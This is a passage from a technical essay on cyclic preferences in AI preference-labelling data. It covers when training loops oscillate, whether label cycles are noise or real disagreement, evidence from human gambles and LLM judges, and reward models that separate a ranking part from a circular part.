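Ng, Harada and Russell solve this by giving each situation a number and basing the extra reward for a move on the difference between the two numbers. With the Bradley-Terry scores, the assistant would lose 0.27 by moving from A to C and then gain 0.13 twice, so a full cycle would earn nothing, apart from rounding. This is a good argument for a scalar score when an agent earns rewards step by step. But the developer could also reward only the final draft, by comparing it with one fixed alternative. Both solutions change the agent's rewards without changing the labels.

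### Stopping the loop without changing the labels

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out when repeated training goes round a cycle. They studied identity preference optimisation, a relative of direct preference optimisation that doesn't assume a Bradley-Terry model. Their analysis has four quantities:

- α is how closely the reference model, which anchors each update, follows the current model. At 0 it stays fixed, and at 1 it is always the current model.
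- λ is the share of responses that come from the current model rather than a fixed source.
- β is how strongly each update responds to the preferences.
- a is how far each majority in the cycle is above 50%.

For a symmetrical cycle of three responses, with equal starting probabilities, the model keeps oscillating around the equilibrium if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

Suppose a cycle has three 70% majorities, so that a is 0.2, and all the responses come from the current model. With a fixed reference model, the oscillation starts once β exceeds about 8.7. With α at 0.9, it starts at about 3.8. If the reference is always the current model, any positive β causes it. A developer can therefore stop the oscillation by anchoring training to a fixed model, mixing in responses from elsewhere or making smaller updates.

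The researchers also ran simulations with preferences derived from Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, in which people score responses on several attributes. They compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen attribute, so the cycles arose because different pairs were judged on different attributes. Across 118 cyclic cases, stronger updates and less anchoring led to larger oscillations on average.

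The same aggressive settings pushed the model towards giving a single response nearly every time in 4,924 cases that were strongly transitive, meaning that the preference for A over C was at least as strong as those for A over B and B over C. Making the labels transitive would therefore replace one failure of the training loop with another.

Some training methods reach an equilibrium even when the preferences are cyclic. Munos and colleagues have the current model compete against a blend of itself and the starting model, and prove that their basic algorithm converges to the equilibrium of a game that penalises drifting from the starting model. Because of this penalty, the 50% guarantee no longer holds exactly. In *COMAL*, Liu and colleagues remove this limitation by solving the penalised game, using the solution as the new reference model, and repeating. They prove that this converges to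 the original equilibrium if each penalised game is solved exactly and the equilibrium uses every response that the starting model could give.

### Is cleaning the labels the cheapest protection?

Exploitability is therefore a reason to constrain the decision rule, which determines what the system does with its comparisons. Someone could reply that cleaning the labels is the easiest way to do that, because once a developer removes the cycles, nobody has to inspect every loop and agent that uses the data.

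A system with a fixed scalar reward model is safe from the money pump even if its training labels contain cycles. A judge that compares responses in pairs is still vulnerable after the cycles are removed from its labels, because it can produce new ones among responses it has never seen. In the retraining loop, removing cycles from each round's labels would change nothing, since no single round contains one. The developer would have to combine the labels from all the rounds, and fitting a single set of scores to the combined labels would stop the loop without first removing the cycles.

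Finding cycles also takes extra labels, because many datasets have only two responses per prompt. Checking every pair takes three comparisons for three responses and six for four.

The reply is more convincing as a case for scalar scores. They take little compute to use, and a developer who releases a judge for others to build on can't know what loops they will put it in. To rank 100 responses, a scalar model evaluates each response once, while a judge that reads two at a time needs 4,950 comparisons to cover every pair. But Zhang and colleagues' general preference model also processes each response only once, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute, so keeping cycles need not require much more.

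Training on cyclic preferences can be simple. Swamy and colleagues prove that one model can learn by competing against itself, where each answer's reward is the share of the model's other answers that it beats. For a language model, this means generating and comparing several answers to every prompt. In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) replace the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which keeps four large models in memory, with a series of simpler prediction problems. They report that their method needs less computation and can be extended to intransitive preferences.

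For many systems, an ordinary safeguard would take even less effort. Like the hotel-booking assistant, the assistant with the three summaries could exclude options it has already rejected. It could also compare all three pairs, draw once from the lottery and stop, which takes half as many comparisons as an average lap of the loop. The number of pairs grows quickly as candidates are added, so a scalar score becomes more attractive when there are dozens.

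A loop can waste money even if its judge has no cycle. Suppose the assistant's judge gives a single noisy verdict each time, with the probabilities from the running example, and the challengers are random. The assistant then replaces its summary after about half of all comparisons and never settles. If the judge uses the Bradley-Terry model's transitive probabilities, the assistant replaces its summary just as often. It no longer tends to cycle in one direction, but it keeps paying for comparisons until the developer adds a stopping rule.

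## Are inconsistent labels only noise?

A labeller can produce a cycle without having cyclic preferences. Suppose a labeller thinks summary A is better than B and B is better than C, but misreads a sentence when comparing A with C and picks C. The three labels form a cycle, but the labeller would normally refuse to trade A for C.

If cycles in the labels are only errors around a transitive ranking, they don't reflect a cyclic preference, and the money-pump argument doesn't apply. Developers would still have a different reason to impose transitivity, since fitting a transitive model is a sensible way to filter out the errors. The Bradley-Terry model does this by treating each label as a noisy measurement of the difference between two scores.

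### How often slips alone make a cycle

Suppose the true ranking is A > B > C, and each of the three labels is right with probability p, independently of the others. A cycle can arise in two ways:

- The labels are A over B, B over C and C over A. The first two are right and the last is wrong, which has probability p²(1 − p).
- The labels are B over A, C over B and A over C. The first two are wrong and the last is right, which has probability p(1 − p)².

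Adding these gives p(1 − p) × (p + 1 − p), which equals p(1 − p). A labeller who is right 90% of the time therefore produces a cycle in 9% of cases, one who is right 75% of the time in 19%, and one who flips a coin in 25%, which is the highest rate that slips of this kind can produce.

Most labeling errors don't create a cycle. At 90% accuracy, 27% of the sets contain at least one wrong label, but only a third of those sets form a cycle. For instance, if the only error is ranking B over A, the labels give the consistent ranking B > A > C.

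The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard, but the best and worst responses are usually easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller who is right 75% of the time about A and B, and about B and C, is right 90% of the time about A and C. The cycle rate is then 11%, not the 19% the formula gives. This makes it hard to infer a labeller's accuracy from a cycle rate. A rate of 9% could come from a labeller who is right 90% of the time on every pair, or from one who is right 78% of the time on neighbouring pairs.

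### Asking the same question many times

One set of three labels can't show whether a cycle was a slip. If the same labeller compares each pair many times, slips should tend to cancel out, and the percentages can be checked against three conditions:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity.** If the labeller picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then they pick A over C at least half the time.
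- **Strong stochastic transitivity.** Under the same conditions, they pick A over C at least as often as they pick A over B, and at least as often as they pick B over C.
- **The triangle inequality.** The percentages for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to no more than 200%.

The triangle inequality holds for any mixture of rankings. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because all three together form a cycle. If the labeller always uses some ranking, even a different one each time, they endorse at most two of these statements on average.

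The conditions can come apart, as these examples show:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | Holds | Holds | Holds (156%) |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | Holds | Fails | Holds (180%) |
| 70% | 70% | 40% | Fails | Fails | Holds (200%) |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | Holds | Fails | Fails (210%) |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | Fails | Fails | Fails (210%) |

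The Bradley-Terry model predicts the top row. It satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, as does any other model in which a labeller compares two scores with independent noise added to each. A failure of the strong condition therefore rules out this kind of noise.

It doesn't rule out every kind of slip. In the second row, the labeller may have the ranking A > B > C and find A and C harder to compare, perhaps because one is a bullet list and the other a story. The more frequent answer would then still match that ranking on every pair. Only a failure of the weak condition means that the more frequent answers form a cycle.

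The third row, the running example of the three summaries, fails the weak condition but narrowly satisfies the triangle inequality. This is expected, because a hundred labellers with three different rankings can produce those percentages.

A single person's most frequent choices can also form a cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an academic adviser whose student offers her a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. She explains that she always picks the closer place and that she teaches in a different building each day. She has a ranking on every occasion, and none of her choices is a mistake.

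The fourth row describes another adviser from the same paper. No mixture of rankings could produce this adviser's choices, even though they look more sensible because the majorities form a ranking. Someone who ranks A above B on 90% of days and B above C on 90% of days must rank A above C on at least 80% of days.

But satisfying the triangle inequality doesn't prove that a labeller has transitive preferences. Suppose a labeller really does prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but slips on 40% of labels. Each percentage is then 60%, and the total of 180% is within the limit. The inequality can detect this labeller's cycle only if they slip on less than a third of labels. For the statistical test, Regenwetter and colleagues also assume that a person draws a ranking from the mixture at random for each choice, according to Birnbaum's (2011) *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. Someone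 who keeps one ranking for a whole session and changes it overnight breaks that assumption. Asking every question twice in a session helps, because two different answers a few minutes apart are more likely to reflect a slip than a change of ranking.

### Do people have cyclic preferences?

Psychologists have argued about this since 1969, when Amos Tversky published an experiment with five gambles. The chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 in gamble A to 11/24 in gamble E, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Tversky thought that people might ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but notice the larger difference between A and E and take the better odds. Someone who did this would prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E to A.

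Tversky picked eight students from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices. The students compared each pair of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between. Some of them violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky concluded that individuals can have intransitive preferences.

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution, and that only one of the violations of transitivity was statistically significant with the right one. Regenwetter and colleagues later tested the same data against the triangle inequality. Six of the eight students violated it, but only one by more than chance could explain.

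They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates, who each made 818 choices among gambles. These included Tversky's gambles, converted to 2007 dollars; a set with equal average winnings; and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the triangle inequality significantly, and both came from the same person. Chance alone could produce two or three at the usual 5% threshold. The test detected 77% of the violations that the researchers simulated, so it was capable of finding real ones.

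The experiment also shows why counting cycles is a poor test. Taken one round at a time, each set of a student's 20 rounds of answers contains 200 triples that could form a cycle. The two sets that broke the inequality had 29 and 46 cycles. But 12 sets that passed had more than 29, and one had 55, slightly more than the 50 that coin flips would produce on average. A person who is nearly indifferent between the gambles makes many cycles without having a cyclic preference, while a few firm choices on certain pairs are enough to break the inequality.

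Choices can be erratic without being intransitive in other settings too. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the same mixture test to repeated choices by patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe, and found those choices erratic but consistent with transitive preferences.

Other researchers find systematic patterns as well as noise. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, present a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, and fit it to data from six replications of Tversky's task. The model fits most individuals well, and many of them violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicts. This is evidence against the view that inconsistent choices are only mistakes in following one fixed ranking, but a person who switches between rankings could also violate weak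 stochastic transitivity.

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) also consider how long people take to answer. People usually decide faster when they have a clear preference, so choosing C over A quickly and often is stronger evidence of a preference than choosing it slowly and inconsistently. Using response times and choice frequencies from two datasets, they conclude that a substantial share of transitivity violations reflect nontransitive preferences rather than noisy choices by people with transitive ones.

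The human evidence therefore supports a limited version of the reply. Many cycles in human choices are compatible with transitive preferences, especially if preferences can vary between occasions, but at least some people's cycles seem to be more than slips. Nearly all of this evidence concerns gambles, where people trade off two numbers, so it is uncertain how far it applies to judgments about text.

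### The same gambles, with language models

One part of the test is easier with a language model, because researchers can read the probability it gives each possible answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated choices. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) did this for 20 open models in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, using Tversky's gambles and similar ones. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

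Each model was tested in 30 conditions, with five sets of gambles each presented in six formats. Models trained to follow instructions satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in about 24 of the 30 on average, and models without that training in about 20. Across all the models, 330 of 6,000 triples formed a cycle, and 222 of those cycles ran in the direction Tversky predicted for people.

These cycles count against the noise explanation because they are in the models' own probabilities, so collecting more answers from the same model to the same prompts would only confirm them. Their direction alone wouldn't refute that explanation, because errors around a fixed ranking also produce one kind of cycle more often than the other, in the ratio p to 1 − p.

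Small changes in the task also affected consistency. Writing the odds as percentages instead of fractions raised the share of conditions that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity from 70% to 78%. When the prompts for 12 of the models included a record of the last ten choices, the average number of conditions that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity fell from 23 to 11, and the number that satisfied the triangle inequality fell from 26 to 17. A developer who has a model label many pairs in one long conversation may therefore get more cycles than one who starts a new conversation for each pair.

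Satisfying the triangle inequality was not always a good sign. The models did so more often at higher temperatures, which spread probability more evenly over the possible answers. Song and colleagues point out that this is probably because the choices become closer to coin flips, which pass any mixture test.

### Cycles in judgments of text

Developers are more interested in how models compare responses. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, both since superseded. They compared answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its verdicts.

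They chose sets of three models with different gaps in ability, and counted how often the judge's preferences among the three answers formed a cycle:

| Gap between first and second model | Gap between second and third | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

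Much of this fits the noise explanation. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models it was comparing were about equally good, which is when slips should be most common. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate was close to the 25% expected from coin flips, whichever models it compared.

But GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were not random. For more than 96% of the instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts. A judge that favours one position does so consistently, so asking it again in the same order will not reveal the bias. Averaging over both orders cancels the bias, but often leaves a near tie, with the result determined by tiny differences.

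Position bias didn't explain all the cycles either, because GPT-4-Turbo still made some on instructions where all three of its verdicts were the same in both orders. Xu and colleagues attribute these to hidden criteria that produce rock-paper-scissors preferences when the answers are of similar quality. They also found that asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles, and that allowing it to declare a tie increased both.

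The inconsistency affected the benchmark's results. The researchers used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all of them, and two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models on average. Yet there were no cycles among the models' overall win rates. GPT-4-Turbo drew with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a perfectly consistent scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. Averaging over many instructions had removed the cycles but left smaller inconsistencies.

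Cycles also appear when models judge the kind of responses that developers use for training. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models compare responses from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and varied the order. They counted a violation when the judge put A over B and B over C but not A over C. The violation rate was 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0% when the models judged only how well the responses followed instructions. This drop is consistent with some cycles arising because the judge uses different criteria for different pairs.

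Stronger models do not always produce fewer cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports transitivity violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It treats some sets of three answers as untestable, so these rates aren't strictly comparable with the others.

All of these rates are below 25%, so slips alone could produce any of them. By the p(1 − p) formula, UltraFeedback's 7.6% corresponds to a judge that is right 92% of the time, and 10.8% to one that is right 88% of the time. Finding out whether slips are the cause requires repeating the comparisons.

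### Seven models, four tasks

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did so with seven open models. They used four tasks, each with 50 items:

- Which of two jokes is funnier?
- Which of two people should a runaway car sacrifice? The people came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.
- Which of two US cities has the larger population?
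- Which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life?

In each task, every model compared all 1,225 pairs several times, in both orders and with four wordings of the question. The researchers named the options with random letters so that a preference for the letter "A" over "B" couldn't affect the results.

They then tested whether independent noise around a single ranking could explain the answers:

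1. They sorted the items by their average share of wins.
2. For every three items, they compared the share of wins for the top item over the bottom one with the other two shares. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as both, so they recorded any shortfall from the larger of the two, and averaged the shortfalls.
3. They fitted the best noise-only account of the data, a curve in which a larger gap in average wins never means a smaller chance of winning. This allows for many kinds of noise, not only the Bradley-Terry kind.
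4. They simulated 1,000 datasets from that curve and checked how often the shortfall was as large as the real one.

The answers were almost always less consistent than the simulations. To check that mixing different prompts hadn't caused this, the researchers repeated the test separately for each combination of wording and order. In every model and task for which they report results, the shortfall in consistency was still significantly larger than noise would produce.

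In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The size of the departure varied a lot. GPT-OSS 20B's shortfall on the moral dilemmas was typically 2.6 percentage points larger than noise would produce, and OLMo 3 7B's was 9.2 points larger. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the difference was only 0.02 points. With thousands of comparisons, even a departure that small can be statistically significant, but a developer could safely ignore it.

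Chawla and colleagues test the strong condition, which can fail without any cycle. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, make the difference precise by splitting a set of preferences into a part that follows a ranking and a part that goes round in a circle. Suppose the ranking part puts A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and A ahead of C by 2. The circular part adds some amount b to the first two leads and takes b away from the third:

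| b | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | A single set of scores fits exactly |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Strong transitivity holds |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Strong transitivity fails, but A > B > C |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | −1 | Cycle |

So the preferences can contain a sizeable circular part and still form a ranking. The results from the seven models show that independent noise doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, but they don't show that most of the models' preferences are cyclic.

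### One ranking or several?

Chawla and colleagues propose that the models, like the adviser with three classrooms, draw on several rankings. For each answer, their mixture model first selects one of up to five lists of scores at random. The answer then either follows the Bradley-Terry formula for that list or, with some probability, is a coin flip. The coin flip allows for cases in which a model picks at random instead of deciding.

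They summarise the result as an effective number of rankings. It is 1 if a single ranking accounts for all the answers, 2 if two rankings account for half each, and somewhere in between if one dominates:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
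| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

An asterisk marks a fit that didn't converge properly. The highest numbers are also rough, because in tests on synthetic data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

A model with more lists of scores can always fit its training data more closely, so the researchers also tested the mixture on pairs they had held back. In most cases, it predicted these at least as well as a single ranking did. The improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

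On the moral dilemmas, some of the rankings make sense as ethical views. In the human answers, the mixture model found a main ranking that favors sparing children and pregnant women, and a less common one that favors sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the main human one. Gemma 3 12B's two largest rankings matched neither human ranking, even though both models belong to the Gemma family.

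The cases with a single ranking are harder to interpret. In eight of the 28 combinations, the effective number of rankings is 1.0, yet the earlier test rejected independent noise around a single ranking in all eight. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives is the clearest example. Its answers departed from the noise-only account by nearly 8 percentage points, among the largest departures in the study, but the mixture model found only one ranking.

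Neither independent slips nor a mixture of rankings explains the inconsistency in these cases. The errors may be correlated, so that a model that overrates an isotope in one comparison also overrates it in similar ones. Some pairs may be harder to compare than others the same distance apart in the ranking. Or the model may have a stable disposition to choose in cycles. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from multiple rankings, and that nothing outside the choices confirms that the rankings exist inside the models.

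### Cities can't form a cycle

On the factual tasks, the models' answers about cities were inconsistent in ways that independent noise doesn't explain. Unusual but legitimate evaluations can't explain cycles in these answers either. If Chicago has more people than Houston, and Houston has more than Phoenix, then Chicago has more than Phoenix, so any cycle contains at least one wrong answer.

Much of the inconsistency came from particular cities. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. It came 41st in the ranking that accounted for most of DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers, but third, almost level with New York, in two others that together accounted for 41% of the weight. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in 13.8% of triples that included Denver, compared with 5.7% of all triples in the dataset. The same happened with Louisville in Qwen 2.5 14B's answers.

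These are systematic errors. As with slips, there is a correct ranking and the model gets it wrong, but these errors recur on the same items, so averaging more answers from the same model won't remove them. They also weaken the noise reply to the money pump, because a system that traded on its estimates could lose money as reliably from a stable mistake about Denver as from a stable preference.

Judges of text make systematic errors too. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of responses that a judge had already compared and rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. The judge then reversed its preference in about 35% of cases, but in only about 9% when it scored each response separately. If a feature like tone sways some comparisons more than others, it can produce a cycle that recurs every time the judge compares the same responses.

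A system can also be consistent but wrong. Three of the seven models had a single ranking for half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge of the subject may fall back on one uninformative ranking. Removing any remaining cycles from such answers would not make them more accurate.

### What to do about each kind of cycle

If the cycles are slips, the developer should collect more labels for each pair and take the majority, or fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the labels. For a labeller who is right 75% of the time on every pair, single labels on three items form a cycle 19% of the time, majorities of five labels 9%, and majorities of 11 labels 3%. Developers can then reasonably build transitivity into the model without relying on a money-pump argument.

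More labels have the opposite effect when the labeller switches between rankings. In the running example, each additional label makes the majority cycle more certain. The developer needs to find out what changes between occasions, such as the wording of the question, the purpose of the summary or, in a pooled dataset, the person giving the label. Someone who knew which building the adviser was teaching in each day could predict all her choices with a simple ranking for that day.

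Correcting systematic errors requires evidence from outside the labels. A developer can look up Denver's population, check a summary against the article, or have a different model judge the same pairs in both orders. Scoring each response separately may also help, because a change of tone affected separate scores much less than pairwise comparisons. Forcing the existing labels into a ranking is riskier, because it may only move Denver to a position between third and 41st.

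The labeller may also have made no mistake and be following a rule that produces cycles, such as preferring whichever summary wins on most criteria. Changing the labels would then make them a less accurate record of that rule. A developer who doesn't want the cycle should change the rule, for example by asking labellers to add up each summary's points.

Most preference datasets can't be used to tell these cases apart, because the same labeller rarely judges the same pair more than once. A developer could run a small audit in which one labeller compares each pair among three responses 20 times, for a total of 60 labels per prompt. Doing this for a few dozen prompts would show whether the cycles tend to disappear with repetition. If the labeller is a model whose output probabilities are available, the audit takes only six queries per prompt, one for each pair in each order.

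## Can a cycle carry information worth keeping?

Some cycles will remain after an audit that repeats every comparison. The labellers were paying attention and would give the same answers again, but majorities still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Removing such a cycle may also remove true information about the labellers or the responses. The information lost depends on whether the cycle comes from pooling people who disagree, judging on several criteria, or making labellers pick a winner between responses they can't compare.

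### A hundred people who disagree

The majorities of 70%, 70% and 60% in the running example could come from 40 labellers who rank the summaries A > B > C, 30 who rank them B > C > A, and 30 who rank them C > A > B. Each of these labellers is consistent, and no trader can money-pump any of them.

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet described how majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter has a ranking. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so any pool of labellers can be described by the share who hold each ranking. When Liu and colleagues drew these shares at random, about 6% of the pools had a majority cycle.

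A cycle is therefore a fairly specific fact about a pool. In this example, if every labeller has some ranking, the percentages determine how many people hold each one. People who hold one of the three rankings above agree with exactly two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", while people who hold any other ranking agree with only one. The percentages add up to 200%, so everyone must agree with two statements and hold one of those three rankings. The 40% who reject "C over A" must then rank the summaries A > B > C, the 30% who reject "A over B" must rank them B > C > A, and the 30% who reject "B over C" must rank them C > A > B.

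Suppose the developer replaces the labels with the ranking A > B > C. The data then look as if all hundred people liked A best and C least. An assistant that always gives A will give 30 of them the summary they like least. If the three groups were specialists, students and people reading on their phones, the assistant could have asked each reader which group they were in and given them their favourite.

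But cycles are a poor way to detect disagreement, since most mixed pools don't have one. Recording who gave each label is more reliable.

### Who sets the agenda?

The best argument for removing a majority cycle concerns power. Suppose the hundred labellers form a committee that votes on two summaries and then puts the winner against the third:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
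|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A, 70 to 30 | A or C | C, 60 to 40 |
| B or C | B, 70 to 30 | B or A | A, 70 to 30 |
| C or A | C, 60 to 40 | C or B | B, 70 to 30 |

Whoever sets the order of comparison decides the result, because the summary that enters last always wins. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, list this among the penalties for intransitive choice, alongside the money pump. A developer who runs responses through a knockout tournament also sets this order, perhaps without noticing.

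This is a real problem, but the labels are not wrong. To turn the majority for C over A into a majority for A over C, the developer would have to record at least 11 people as saying the opposite of what they think. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that societies can hardly be said to have preferences, so the cycle is a property of majority rule. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter on Econlib, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock likewise ask whether the group or each participant is the decision-maker before applying any standard of rationality. A majority cycle looks like a contradiction only if the group is the decision-maker.

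Changing the voting rule can shift the agenda-setter's power to whoever draws up the shortlist. If the committee holds all three pairwise votes and adds up each summary's totals, it chooses A, with 110 votes to B's 100 and C's 90, whatever the order. But if someone withdraws B, C beats A by 60 to 40. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, every rule for combining rankings breaks at least one of a few conditions that seem reasonable. Agenda control is therefore a reason to choose the rule carefully and fix the order or the shortlist in advance, rather than to edit the votes.

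The case is different when several people decide on behalf of one. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give the example of a panel of doctors choosing a treatment for a patient. Only the patient's welfare counts, so the panel's choices should perhaps be as consistent as one person's. Labellers who say which summary they like resemble voters, but those who check summaries for factual errors resemble the doctors, and a majority cycle among them means that some of them are wrong.

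A developer can find out which situation they are in by asking each labeller to rank all three summaries and say what they would use them for.

### Three criteria, two wins each

One person can also produce a stable cycle. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that circular preferences are to be expected when people judge by many criteria. In an experiment that Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe, May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners:

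| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as would someone who chose whichever option was better on more attributes.

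Careless answers could explain either the number of cycles or their shared direction, but are unlikely to explain both. Independent slips produce a cycle rate near 25% only if people answer almost at random, and random answers produce cycles in both directions equally often. The chance that 17 such cycles would all run the same way is about one in 65,000.

May seems to overstate the case when he takes evidence of this kind to suggest that utility theory cannot describe many people's economic preferences even approximately. The other 45 students had rankings, and 21 of them simply ranked the candidates by intelligence. Wang, He and He (2021), in *Transitive mate preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between potential partners and found few cycles. Transitive models fitted the choices better than intransitive ones, and the strictest transitive model fitted best.

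Counting wins across criteria can produce a cycle even when the rule requires a large margin of victory. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine a rule that ranks one option above another only if it wins on at least 11 of 12 criteria. Twelve options are enough to create a cycle under this rule. Suppose the first criterion ranks them from 1 to 12, the second ranks them from 2 to 12 and then 1, and so on, moving the top option to the bottom each time. Option 1 then beats option 2 on every criterion except the second, option 2 beats option 3 on every criterion except the third, and so on, until option 12 beats option 1 on every criterion except the first.

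If a labeller picks whichever response wins on more criteria, changing "C over A" to "A over C" makes the data false, because A does not beat C on most criteria. But the cycle is a poor way to store what the labeller knows. The developer can ask about each criterion separately, which takes nine labels for three responses and three criteria. Those labels contain no cycle, and unlike the overall verdicts, they show where each response is strong. To get a consistent overall ranking, the developer still has to decide how much each criterion counts.

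Some cycles of this kind contain little information worth keeping. In a version of an example from Tversky, a manager treats IQ scores less than three points apart as equal and chooses between such candidates by experience. The first candidate has an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience, the second 117 and three years, and the third 119 and none. The manager prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first. Ranking the candidates by IQ alone would remove the cycle and reverse only choices between candidates whom the manager considered equally intelligent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that many intransitive choices may be approximations like this by people whose underlying preferences are transitive.

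### Separating the ranking from the circle

A developer who doesn't know the criteria can still store the cycle separately from the ranking. The split that Singh and Davidov use can be applied to the three summaries by measuring each lead in log odds. A leads B by 0.85, B leads C by 0.85, and C leads A by 0.41. In a perfect set of scores, the leads around the loop would add up to zero, but here they add up to 2.10. Dividing that equally gives a circular part of 0.70 for each comparison, and the rest is the ranking part:

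| Comparison | Lead | Circular part | Ranking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| C over A | 0.41 | 0.70 | −0.29 |

The ranking part is close to what a Bradley-Terry model would learn. The circular part accounts for 92% of the sum of the squared leads, and a scalar model discards all of it.

Huang and colleagues built this split into a reward model. It gives each response a score and a short list of numbers, like those in the general preference model. One response's lead over another is the difference between their scores plus a circular term calculated from the two lists.

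The score is included because the lists alone can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. When each list has two numbers, it places its response at an angle around a point, and each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. A response could beat every member of a cycle only if they all lay within the half turn ahead of it, but the members of a cycle have to be spread all the way round. A high enough score lets the response beat them anyway.

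The researchers tested this on synthetic preferences made from UltraFeedback, where each prompt has four responses rated on several qualities. They chose three responses that formed a cycle when each pair was judged on a different quality, plus a fourth that beat all three. The hybrid model identified the winner faster than a general preference model with four numbers per response, and its final accuracy was higher. This shows that the model can store a cycle, but the researchers created the cycle by changing the quality from pair to pair, and labelling each comparison with the quality being judged would have stored the same information more clearly.

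The results on ordinary preference data are less decisive. On RewardBench 2, where a reward model usually has to pick the best of four responses, the hybrid averaged 57.6% with a small Gemma model, and the best alternative averaged 56.4%. With a larger Llama model, the averages were 71.0% and 70.1%. But removing one component from another version of the Llama hybrid raised its score by 0.6 points, so differences of this size may not mean much. On questions with several correct answers, the Llama hybrid gained 0.98 points, which is apparently a single question. The researchers also acknowledge that the circular part may have picked up some of the ranking.

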